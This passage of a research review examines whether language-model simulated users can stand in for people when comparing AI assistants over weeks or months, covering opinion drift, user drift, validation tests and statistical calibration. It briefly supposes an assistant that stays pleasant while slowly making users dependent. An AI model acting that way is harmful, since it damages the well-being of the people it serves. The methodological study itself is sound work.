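In other studies, simulated users moved away from neutral views. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), some of the simulated users in a network held fixed, extreme opinions. The others, which used Llama 3.2, moved towards the extremes faster and further than a standard formula predicted. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), groups that started out polarised always ended up agreeing with the statement under discussion. They showed much the same preference for agreement when the statement was reversed.

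The findings differ partly because the researchers compared their simulations with different things. Pohl and colleagues used matched people, while *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an equation in which people repeatedly average others' opinions with their own starting view. Simulated users could become more extreme than the model predicts and still be less extreme than real people.

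The simulated users also read different things. Pohl's participants saw a mixture of arguments or fairly neutral comments, whereas the network contained users who kept repeating an extreme view. The excessive agreement that Chuang and colleagues found could explain both results, since a simulated user that follows whatever it reads would become more moderate in the first case and more extreme in the second. If so, simulated users in a study of assistants would become too neutral when the assistant's replies are balanced and too extreme when they are one-sided.

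The persona may also matter. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that language models amplify the most noticeable traits of the political users they imitate. A persona that gives someone's party is more likely to lead to this exaggeration than one that gives their age and their view on penalty shootouts. Researchers can also design simulations that produce division. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites work in which simulated users drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave them confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. It also cites work in which thousands of simulated users chose their own contacts and became polarised.

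Individual simulated users can also change their views suddenly instead of gradually. One of Chuang's participants distrusted the mainstream news and gave it the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, both before and after the discussion. The untrained Llama model simulating this person wrote that it had changed its mind and ended with a rating of 6. Applying the same correction to every user for a steady drift towards the middle would make this kind of error worse.

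### Training on how people change

Chuang and colleagues reduced the excessive agreement described earlier by training models on people's messages, but this worked less well on topics that were not in the training data. When people discussed these topics, the spread of their private opinions fell by 0.08. Among simulated users based on Qwen3.5-4B, it fell by 0.67 before training and by 0.30 after, still more than three times the human figure.

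This remedy assumes that people change their minds over months the same way they do in a short discussion with strangers. The participants gave their final opinion right after the discussion, so the data can't show whether a change lasted until the next day.

### Fixing resistance to change

Another option is to take the decision about how far to move away from the language model. Belief Engine, Yang and colleagues' program, extracts the arguments from each message, scores their strength and calculates the new belief with a formula. The language model then writes a reply that fits this belief. The formula is

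$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i g_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, $s_i$ is its strength from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the belief on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight $g_i$ has one value, called anchoring, for arguments that form the starting belief and another, called uptake, for later arguments. For an undecided user, one argument of strength 0.8 raises the belief to 0.04 if uptake is 0.1, or to 0.14 if uptake is 0.4.

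The team tested the formula on 2,495 participants from Chuang's discussions, giving it their real first opinions and the messages they had received. On the scale from −1 to 1, its typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 0.466. Assuming that nobody changed their mind gave an error of 0.489, so the formula's error was only about 5 percent lower. More than half of the participants (1,379) gave the same answer before and after the discussions.

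No single pair of settings suited everyone. The formula needed high uptake to fit people who moved in the direction of the arguments, and almost none to fit those whose opinions stayed the same. Another 400 people moved against the arguments, and no setting explained their changes well. Separate settings for each group made the errors much smaller for people who had followed the arguments. But the researchers had sorted people by how their opinions had changed, so nobody knows which group Ruth belongs to before a simulation starts.

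The formula also makes assumptions that matter more over months than over minutes. One is that accepted arguments don't fade with time. Another is that when two arguments on the same side are very similar, only the stronger one counts. An assistant that repeated the same claim about magnesium every day would therefore have almost no further effect on the simulated user after the first day, even if repetition persuades real people.

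A simpler way to correct resistance is to keep drawing the simulated user back towards her starting view. In the invented example, if each round also takes her 12 percent of the way back to 6, her view settles at 5.6 instead of sliding to 4.3. Now suppose the assistant really lowers the person's view by 0.02 points per round, so that it reaches 4.8 after 60 rounds. The simulated view would then be about 3.8 without the correction, which is too low, and about 5.5 with it, which is too high because the correction counteracts the assistant's real effect as well as the simulator's error.

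Some evidence supports at least reminding the model of the person's starting view. When Chuang and colleagues removed the person's initial opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's instructions, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. But a reminder may not be enough for every model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families move towards a position of their own, different from the opinion they started with.

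*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each simulated user a setting for how it revises beliefs, then checks whether the setting works as intended by trying to recover it from what the user writes. If this succeeds, the simulated user is behaving as designed, though the design may still not match the person being simulated.

### Resetting to human data

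Researchers could also stop the simulation at intervals and replace the simulated beliefs with measured ones. Resetting the invented user to 6 every 10 rounds would keep her error to about half a point. This assumes the simulator is accurate enough between resets and the measurements come from people who had the same experience. If the new values come from people who never used the assistant, each reset also erases any effect the assistant had.

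The reset has to include the user's memory too. If Ruth's belief returns to 6 but her notes still describe her growing doubts, the language model has two conflicting accounts of her and may follow the notes. The assistant's saved notes cause a similar problem, because the assistant will keep responding to Ruth as they describe her.

Suitable measurements are hard to find. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) points out that national polls are too infrequent to track how opinions move, laboratory experiments are often small and artificial, and social media data are noisy. To test simulated users of an assistant, researchers would need to survey real users after two weeks of use, then four, and so on. Four such surveys over two months would be a longitudinal study, though a small group of participants might be enough to show when the simulated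 beliefs start to diverge from real ones.

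## Does a simulated comparison of two assistants isolate the effect of the assistant?

A simulator with all these faults might still be good enough for comparing two assistants. Suppose simulated users rate everything one point too high. If they give one assistant 8 and another 7, real people would give them 7 and 6, and the difference is still one point. Developers often care most about the difference, such as whether a new version leaves users lonelier than the old one, so they could accept a simulator that is wrong about both by the same amount.

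This defence works only if the error is the same under both assistants, and it may not be. For example, a simulated user who reacts too weakly to confident wording will misjudge a confident assistant more than a hesitant one. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the two assistants may end up talking to different users, even if every persona is identical. They call this user drift.

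### How an assistant changes who the user is

Their example is a test of two health coaches. The persona describes the user only as a 30-year-old man. One coach asks about his exercise in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity more generally. The language model playing him isn't told how fit he is, so it fills the gap with whatever suits the conversation. It may make him a serious athlete when he talks to the technical coach and someone less active when he talks to the other. If he is more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have invented a man who is easier to please.

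A real trial assigns coaches at random, so a user's initial fitness doesn't affect which coach he gets. But language models are trained mostly on text about people who chose for themselves. Athletes seek out technical coaches, so when the coach talks technically, the model is more likely to simulate the user as an athlete.

Let $a$ be the assistant, $L$ the traits in the persona, $x$ a full set of traits including the unstated ones, and $Y$ the user's response, such as a satisfaction score. $Y(a)$ is the response a person would give if assigned to assistant $a$. The average responses are then

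$$\text{Randomised trial:}\quad E[Y(a)\mid L]=\sum_x E[Y\mid a,x,L]\;P(x\mid L)$$

$$\text{Simulation:}\quad E[Y\mid a,L]=\sum_x E[Y\mid a,x,L]\;P(x\mid a,L)$$

The first term after each sum is how a person with traits $x$ responds to assistant $a$, and it is the same in both formulas. The last term is the share of users who have those traits. That share doesn't depend on the assistant in the trial, but it does in the simulation, because the model infers the user's traits from text that includes the assistant's messages. A simulator could therefore predict perfectly how every type of person responds and still get the comparison wrong.

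Suppose that 40 percent of simulated users are easily pleased under assistant A and 55 percent are under assistant B. Easily pleased users give either assistant a 4, and everyone else gives either assistant a 2. The average is 2.8 for A and 3.1 for B, so B appears better by 0.3 although no user would rate the two differently. If every user rated B 0.2 lower than A, B would still come out ahead by 0.1. Running more conversations would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias.

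### Asking about things that can't have changed

To detect user drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, a tool from epidemiology. These are measures that the treatment cannot affect in real people, such as race. After the conversation, the researchers ask the simulated user about one of these measures. If simulated users answer differently depending on the assistant, the two assistants have been talking to different populations.

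A good control must also be related to the unstated traits that matter. Blood group would meet the first requirement, but it probably wouldn't reveal a difference in how easily users are pleased.

The team measures the difference with the total variation distance. If $z$ stands for the possible answers and the two assistants are numbered 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z\bigl|P(z\mid a=1,L)-P(z\mid a=0,L)\bigr|$$

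In the invented example, the easily pleased share is 15 points higher under B and the other share is 15 points lower. The distance between the groups is half the sum of these absolute differences, or 0.15, which is the share of users who would have to change type for the groups to match. Multiplying it by the two-point gap between the types gives the false effect of 0.3. In practice, a team can't do this multiplication because it sees only answers about race or party, not the hidden type. The team can use the distance as a sign that the comparison may be biased, but not to estimate by how much.

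Lin and colleagues point out that chance alone also keeps the distance above zero. If a persona has 30 conversations with each assistant and gives evenly split answers to a yes-or-no question, the expected distance without any drift is about 0.10. With five conversations each, it is about 0.25. A team could estimate the distance due to chance in its own study by comparing two batches of conversations with the same assistant.

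### Borders, books and films

Lin and colleagues tested six models as simulated users: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-30B. At first, the personas specified only age and sex. Most models played 100 personas with 30 trials each, but Gemini 3 Flash played only 10 with five trials each.

In the first setting, the user read a statement saying either that border security should be a top concern or that enforcement matters less than reform. The user then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In separate copies of the conversation, the program asked about control outcomes, which were citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other policy priorities.

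The other two settings were closer to a comparison of assistants. The user asked for a book or a film, and Gemma 4 31B played the recommender, with instructions to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably. After a few turns, the user rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls were the same four demographic questions and whether the user had already heard of the title.

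For most models, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. In the survey, this drift was largest for Gemma 3 4B, but in the film setting both it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from a conversation. Gemma 3 4B's drift in the survey is evidence against this explanation, so the question remains unsettled.

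Some of the controls are more convincing than others. A statement about border security can't change anyone's race, but it might briefly make a real person think terrorism is more urgent or call themselves a little more conservative, so a difference in those answers could partly be a real effect. Demographic controls avoid this problem, but they probably missed some of the drift for some models in the book setting, where the demographic answers barely differed even while the estimated effect was still shifting.

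### Filling in the persona

The proposed remedy is to write the missing traits into the persona, so that fewer are left for the model to fill in. The program runs the conversations with both assistants and asks the simulated users about a trait such as income. For each persona, it pools the answers from both conditions, picks one at random and adds it to the persona. It then restarts from an empty conversation, using the same expanded persona for both assistants, and repeats the process until the distance falls below a chosen threshold. If the answers came from only one condition, the whole study would be filled with the kind of user that one assistant brings out.

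The team added traits two at a time. They started with region, income, education, marital status and religion, then moved to 20 questions related to the topic, such as whether the user works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

In the survey, the distance had fallen for most models by the end. In both recommendation settings, it fell clearly for Gemma 4 31B but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects also moved over the first few repetitions and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. The settled estimates could still be wrong, because the controls may have missed some of the drift.

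For several models in the survey, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the distance rose when the team added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when it added religion and the questions tied to the topic. Lin and colleagues compare the increase to ordinary statistics, where correcting for only some of the relevant variables can increase a bias. A model given a bare persona may tend to simulate a political moderate whichever statement comes first, while a persona described as a married, well-paid Southerner may give it enough detail to simulate a definite partisan, whose party then depends on the statement. Whatever the cause, the increase is a problem because generic demographics are what researchers most often put in a persona.

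Filling in the persona can also change the whole simulated population. With Gemma 4 31B, some control answers shifted together in both conditions over the repetitions. The comparison then becomes fairer, but the simulated users may no longer represent the people the team wanted to study.

### The same problem in a supermarket

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found similar confounding in shopping decisions. They had GPT-4o-mini play a customer who sees one of 40 products at a price between zero and twice the usual. When they raised the price, the model also reported a higher price for the customer's last purchase and for rival products, although a randomly set price can't affect either. As prices rose, simulated demand first rose and then fell, while about 1,000 Americans who answered the same questions bought less.

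Here too, more detail helped only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the rival's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are far less calculating. In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually expanded the persona from 14 traits to 30, and the errors shrank at first and then grew, perhaps because the model gave weight to every trait in the prompt.

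They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. When they stated in the prompt that the price had been drawn at random, predictions improved for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from mentioning the random draw. Making one prediction as an expert also differs from keeping up a conversation as a user. A team could try telling the simulated user that her assistant was chosen at random and that its manner has nothing to do with her, then check whether the control answers move closer together.

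*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) disputes that this is confounding. It points out that people in experiments also fill in missing details, and that what they fill in can depend on the treatment. For example, a participant who sees an expensive cola may imagine an expensive shop. On this view, the simulated experiment is properly randomised, and the question is whether its result applies in other settings. That seems right for assumptions about the surroundings. If a coach's vocabulary makes real users think the product is meant for professionals, their reaction to that is part of the coach's effect. The argument is much less convincing for assumptions about the user's own past, because the way a coach talks can't change whether a real participant has been an athlete all their life.

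### Would months of conversation make it worse?

The recommendation conversations lasted only a few turns, and Lin and colleagues did not vary their length. What follows is therefore inference.

Each reply from the assistant gives the simulating model more evidence about what type of user it is simulating. Suppose that 40 percent of simulated users start out as the easily pleased type, and that each reply from assistant B multiplies the odds of being that type by 1.1, while A's replies have no effect. Under B, the share rises to 42 percent after one reply, 63 percent after 10 and 92 percent after 30. With the same scores as before, the false effect is 0.05 after one reply, 0.47 after 10 and 1.04 after 30, so a team that checked for drift after only one reply would probably have missed it.

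The simulated user's own messages can also make a guess about her permanent. Ruth's persona does not say whether she lives alone. Suppose one assistant asks about her evenings while the other discusses only magnesium doses. On day 3, Ruth tells the first assistant that the house has been quiet since her husband died. The simulation saves the remark to her memory, so she is a widow for the remaining 57 days. With the other assistant the subject never comes up, and the model may be simulating a married woman. If the first Ruth is lonelier after two months, the assistant will appear to have caused it. The simulation drift described earlier could affect both versions of Ruth equally, but this error exists only in the comparison between them.

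However, most of the drift might happen in the first few exchanges and then stop, because later replies can change Ruth less once she has said something definite about herself. Researchers could test this by asking the control questions in side copies of the conversation after rounds 1, 10 and 60.

They would have to choose the questions carefully, because a real person's income, friendships and churchgoing can change over two months, and an assistant might even cause those changes. Facts from before the study are safer, such as where Ruth grew up or whether she was already a widow on day 1.

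### How often do simulated effects match real ones?

User drift doesn't seem to ruin every comparison, because the best-known test suggests that simulated experiments can predict real ones well. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* describes how Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and two colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 476 treatments from past experiments, such as reading a text or watching a video. The simulated effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The accuracy was the same for studies published after GPT-4's training, so the model can't just have remembered the results.

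However, the correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects correctly. It would still have been 0.85 if every predicted effect had been twice as large. According to Gui and Toubia, GPT-4 did systematically overestimate the effects, which made its errors large compared with those of human forecasters. User drift could produce this pattern. If a pro-vaccine text leads the model to imagine someone who already trusts doctors, the simulated effect will have the right sign but be too large. Other faults could do the same, and nobody measured negative controls in that study. Exaggeration by a constant factor would be easy to correct with some human data, and Hullman (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argues that such calibration can keep estimates valid under explicit assumptions.

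The 476 treatments also covered a wide range of topics, so they are easier to rank correctly than two slightly different versions of one assistant. Most were short messages in survey experiments and had little opportunity to change the user.

Later results were more mixed. Gui and Toubia report that simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments reproduced only about half of the effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Missing interactions is a serious weakness when comparing assistants, because a style of reply could harm only people who are already isolated.

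Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested something close to the defence at the start of this section. They used an experiment that tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and had three small language models simulate each participant. On a 100-point scale, the language models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two simple regression models. But they missed the effects of the messages by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. The prompt that made individual answers most accurate made the effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Realistic answers under each assistant therefore don't guarantee a realistic difference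 between assistants, although the models tested are small and now old, and newer ones may do better.

Simulations sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 15 studies of how people think and behave when their privacy is at stake. One of these studies found what researchers call the control paradox: people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. Some of the simulations reversed this effect.

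The persona alone could reverse a result. In another of the original studies, people disclosed more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this when its personas contained only demographics. When the personas also described attitudes relevant to the test, the simulated users distrusted the casual site and disclosed about one-fiftieth as often there as on the professional site. Nobody checked for user drift, and a generally suspicious persona may explain the reversal without it. Still, the errors did not cancel, even though the model and the type of persona were the same for both websites.

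The twelve models in that study scored between 50 and 64 out of 100 on average, but the score is hard to interpret for behaviour. It rises with the size of any effect in the right direction, regardless of how large the effect is in people. Gemini's successful simulation scored 76, which by the study's formula means that simulated users disclosed 11 times as often on the casual site. A simulation with a ratio of 1.4 would have scored only 54, even if it had matched the human ratio exactly.

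A model can also predict an effect without simulating any users. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. For 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. A model that reads the plan can see both conditions and how the researchers will assign people to them, and there is no simulated user to drift. But the forecast depends on an accurate description of the two assistants. If the new version has developed a habit that its developer hasn't noticed, the description will omit it, and someone would first have to hold conversations with the assistant to find it.

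## How can a simulated long-term result be validated?

Vivalt could score the models' forecasts because researchers had since published the results of the studies. Teams could check a simulation of two months with an assistant the same way, but most rely on easier tests. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest and, for each, describes a simulator that could pass it and still mislead.

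| Test | A simulator that could pass and still mislead |
|---|---|
| Its transcripts look human | Writes like Ruth but changes its mind at random |
| Its summary statistics match people's | Has the right average but gives the large changes to the wrong people |
| Its single belief changes match people's | Is off by 0.05 points each time, which adds up over 60 rounds |
| It reacts as people do to an unfamiliar assistant | Gets annoyed like a person but returns the next day as if nothing had happened |
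| It predicts a long study before the results are known | Was lucky, or works only for that assistant and that length of time |

### Transcripts that look human

For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and a shopping assistant. They trained a language model to tell these conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99 percent of the time. A much simpler program using only single words and word pairs was right 92 percent of the time.

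Whether a simulated user passes as human depends on the judge. A language model with no training for the task was right only 57 percent of the time. Another, trained to recognise simulated users that worked from written instructions, classified 96 percent of the conversations from a simulator trained on real shoppers as human. Failing the test doesn't prove that a simulator is unsuitable either. In an article about the project, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking make even the best simulators recognisable. These faults don't necessarily affect how a user's beliefs change.

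### Statistics that match over several days

*PRISM-X* showed that simulated users can match people's averages but mostly fail to match individuals. The same problem appears when researchers follow simulated people over time. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) tested language models on 300 simulated employees over six workdays. One model wrote a portrait of each employee and an account of each day. Other models read these and rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety at the end of each day.

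On average, the 34 models that completed the task reproduced the direction of 84 percent of known relationships, such as the one between conscientiousness and engagement at work. In 26 of them, the balance between lasting differences among people and daily changes within a person was about right. But the models generally failed to reproduce the correlations within a person and the distribution of ratings. Larger models were not reliably better. In the best model, the typical size of a person's daily changes was within about 4 percent of the human figure, while in one small model it was off by a factor of about 1.5.

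A long simulation depends on how each person changes over time, such as whether Ruth's trust falls after a disappointing answer. This benchmark tests some of those changes, but it has no assistant and no feedback loop, because every model reads the same prewritten events. It also compares the models' ratings with published averages from other studies, not with ratings from people who lived through those six days.

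Pohl and colleagues criticise other teams for checking only such overall distributions or comparing their simulations with mathematical models. Their own test of single belief changes was stricter because it compared each simulated user with a matched person, but it covered only one change per topic.

### An assistant the simulator has never met

A simulator for testing new assistants has to react realistically to behaviour missing from its training data. Meshi and colleagues built *ConvApparel* to test this. Each participant looked for clothes or shoes in four tasks, and a program randomly sent about 80 percent of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one. The bad assistant misread keywords, talked about irrelevant details and searched a poorly indexed catalogue. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn.

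As intended, participants were less satisfied with the bad assistant than with the good one (average scores of 0.23 and 0.38) and more frustrated (0.16 and 0.06). They also accepted 10.8 percent fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, though this difference was not statistically significant.

The team compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations before each message. The third was trained on the real conversations. In the main test, the second and third had data only from conversations with the good assistant, and the team then had them talk to the bad one.

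Both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The simulator given only instructions largely stayed polite and patient. In the reverse test, the simulator given examples had seen only conversations with the bad assistant, and it adapted to the good one better than the simulator given only instructions did.

Meshi and colleagues call this counterfactual validation. It matters for long-term studies because developers usually want to know about an assistant that people haven't used yet. But the test covered only one kind of bad assistant. Even the good one sometimes frustrated people, so the training data probably included some examples of shoppers reacting to poor advice. An assistant that is always pleasant but slowly makes people dependent would be a harder test, because the early conversations might contain nothing like the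 later ones.

The measure of frustration is also weak. Simulated users can't report feelings they don't have, so a language model rated how satisfied and frustrated they seemed. Its ratings of real conversations agreed fairly well with those of human readers (a Kendall's tau of 0.58 for satisfaction), but only weakly with what the users had reported (0.17). The human readers were no better than the model at guessing what users felt. The test therefore shows that a simulator can look frustrated at the right times. To study loneliness, which people may never mention to an assistant, researchers would need the users' own answers.

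The conversations also averaged fewer than four turns, and no user had to decide whether to return the next day to an assistant that had wasted their time.

### Forecasting a study before it reports

Suppose a six-week trial of two assistants has recruited its participants but has not yet reported its results. A simulation team could take the participants' starting answers, run simulated versions of them with the same two assistants, and publish a dated forecast of the average change with each assistant, the week-by-week changes, and the share of people who get much worse. Once the trial reports its results, the team could compare its errors with those of simpler forecasts, such as that nobody will change.

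A study's publication date matters because the language model may have been trained on the results. Hullman points out that developers of the largest models usually disclose when the training data ends but not what it contains. Results first published after that date can't have been in the data.

A simulator needs a record of correct forecasts across several studies, because a single correct forecast could easily be luck. Random guessing would identify the more harmful of two assistants half the time and rank three assistants correctly one time in six. It would get five out of five two-assistant comparisons right only about 3 percent of the time.

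A search found no simulation that had been tested against a multi-week study of people using an AI assistant, though one may exist. The six-day benchmark comes closest, but no real people experienced its events.

### Human studies that could set the standard

Fang and colleagues' 28-day trial is a good candidate for validating a simulation because it randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions. Each participant used ChatGPT in one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and was asked to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The team measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

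The differences were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, if the published coefficients are in scale points. Their dependence was 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. People who talked about personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. A simulator error of a tenth of a point could easily reverse the ranking for loneliness.

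People's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness at the end, so researchers should score a simulator on how well it predicts the change in loneliness rather than the final level.

People also chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this doesn't prove that the extra time was the cause, because something else may have led them to talk longer. A simulation that gives every user ten exchanges a day couldn't reproduce this link between usage and outcomes.

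*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also shows how quickly attitudes can reverse. The researchers surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Some of them then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot that kept their earlier conversations as context. Participation fell from 110 people in the first week to 84 in the last. The researchers compared participants' ratings of this chatbot and their own companion on 22 measures.

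| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Feeling of a friendly relationship | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

*How much higher people rated their own companion than the study's chatbot.*

People felt more distant from the new chatbot in the second week and then warmed to it again. A simulated user who grew steadily more attached after every session would not reproduce that dip. Hwang and colleagues conclude that 16 of the 22 measures converged during the study, but nine still differed significantly in week 4. Some of the recovery may also have occurred because people who disliked the chatbot left the study. Since everyone used the same chatbot, researchers can use the study to test whether a simulator predicts changes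 from week to week, but not whether it predicts the difference between two assistants.

The 21-day trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with a control activity, so it would suit a test of whether a chatbot has any effect. It also tracked how human the chatbot seemed to participants, which may influence how the chatbot changes them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion improved more in well-being than students without one. It also describes a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with another person.

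Researchers could test whether a change lasts by using the design of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). Its 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, those assigned to an AI discussed each dilemma with it before judging again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. A simulator would have to predict how much of any change remained after two weeks without the AI, which requires a realistic model of forgetting.

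The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the app more at the second survey tended to spend less time with others, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. App use a year earlier had no direct link with later well-being. Because the second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, unhappy people may have turned to the app rather than become unhappy by using it. A simulator that predicted this pattern would therefore not show that the app causes harm.

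### Why resemblance isn't enough

If a simulator predicted several of these studies well, a team might want to use it for the next assistant without collecting new human data. Hullman calls this heuristic validation, because the team trusts the simulator in one setting based on its success in a related one. In statistical calibration, the team instead collects human data for the new question and uses it to correct the simulated estimate.

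The first approach can mislead even when the average error is small, because errors that differ between assistants distort the comparison. Hullman cites a demonstration in which a language model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy, but an analysis using those labels was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

To rule out simulator error as the cause of a simulated difference, a team would have to show that the simulator's errors are unrelated to the assistant, the user's traits and anything else it wants to compare. That requires human data on the same comparison, which the team could use to correct the estimate instead of assuming that the simulator was right.

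### Correcting a simulated estimate

Suppose that 2,000 simulated users talk to an assistant for four weeks and their confidence in a false belief rises by 0.50 points on average. The team also has 100 people, chosen at random from the population that the simulated users represent, use the same assistant for the same four weeks. Their average shift is 0.20. Simulated twins of those 100 people shift by 0.45, so the simulator overstates the change by 0.25 for this group. The corrected estimate is

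$$0.50-(0.45-0.20)=0.25$$

The general formula, with $N$ simulated users and $n$ people, is

$$\hat\theta=\bar f_N-(\bar f_n-\bar y_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the average simulated shift among all $N$ users, $\bar f_n$ is the average among the $n$ twins, and $\bar y_n$ is the average among the people. If the human sample is random, the correction removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever its size or cause.

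The result is slightly above the human average of 0.20 because the twins shifted less than the other simulated users. This suggests that the 100 people happened to be a little less easily influenced than the population. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the twins predict individuals.

### When the twins add almost nothing

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the shifts, which we assume is the same for people and simulated users, and let $r$ be the correlation between people's shifts and those of their twins. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

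$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}+\frac{s^2}{N}$$

The variance of the human average alone is $s^2/n$. With these sample sizes, the correction improves precision only if $r$ is above about 0.53. Below that, the twins make the estimate noisier, and the team would do better to ignore the simulation and report 0.20.

A refinement called prediction-powered inference avoids this loss by giving the simulated data a weight $\lambda$:

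$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_n-\lambda(\bar f_n-\bar f_N)$$

A weight of 1 gives the corrected estimate above, and a weight of 0 gives the human average. The team chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

| Correlation between people and twins | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 people | 438 people |
| 0.5 | 95 people | 131 people |
| 0.2 | 61 people | 104 people |
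| 0 | 49 people | 100 people |

*How many people, without a simulation, would give an equally precise estimate. The calculation uses 100 people and 2,000 simulated users.*

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.19, so the estimate is 0.21 instead of 0.25. The 2,000 simulated users add as much information as four more real people would. Simulating 20,000 wouldn't help much, because each twin predicts its own person poorly.

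Actual gains have been modest. In one study that Hullman cites, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. In another, adding simulated answers to 100 human ones in two surveys produced a gain of up to 14 percent. By the formula used for the table, the first result implies a correlation of roughly 0.35. Changes over several weeks may be harder to predict than single decisions, since Pohl and colleagues found little connection between personal traits and how people changed their minds.

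In the invented study, a correlation of 0.35 would help as much as recruiting about 13 extra people. The 2,000 simulated users would cost about $9,000, assuming ten exchanges a day and the earlier estimate of 1.6 cents per exchange. Hwang and colleagues paid each person $26 for four weekly sessions. Daily use would cost more, and recruitment and staff would add to that, but 13 more volunteers might still be cheaper than the simulation. Calibration is more attractive when suitable people are rare or expensive to recruit, provided the twins predict them well.

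### Why four weeks can't vouch for six months

Suppose the simulated twins shift by 1.50 points by month six. At week four, they had shifted by 0.45 points and the real people by 0.20, an error of 0.25. If that error stays constant, the real six-month shift is 1.25. If the error grows in proportion to the simulated shift, the real shift is 0.67, because people shifted only 44 percent as much as their twins at week four. If people stopped changing after week four, the real shift is still 0.20. The week-four data are consistent with all three possibilities.

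Hwang and colleagues' study shows that an early trend can be a very poor guide to later results. The gap in engagement between people's own companions and the new chatbot grew from 0.28 in week 1 to 0.70 in week 2. A straight line through those two points reaches 1.54 by week 4, but the actual gap that week was 0.28.

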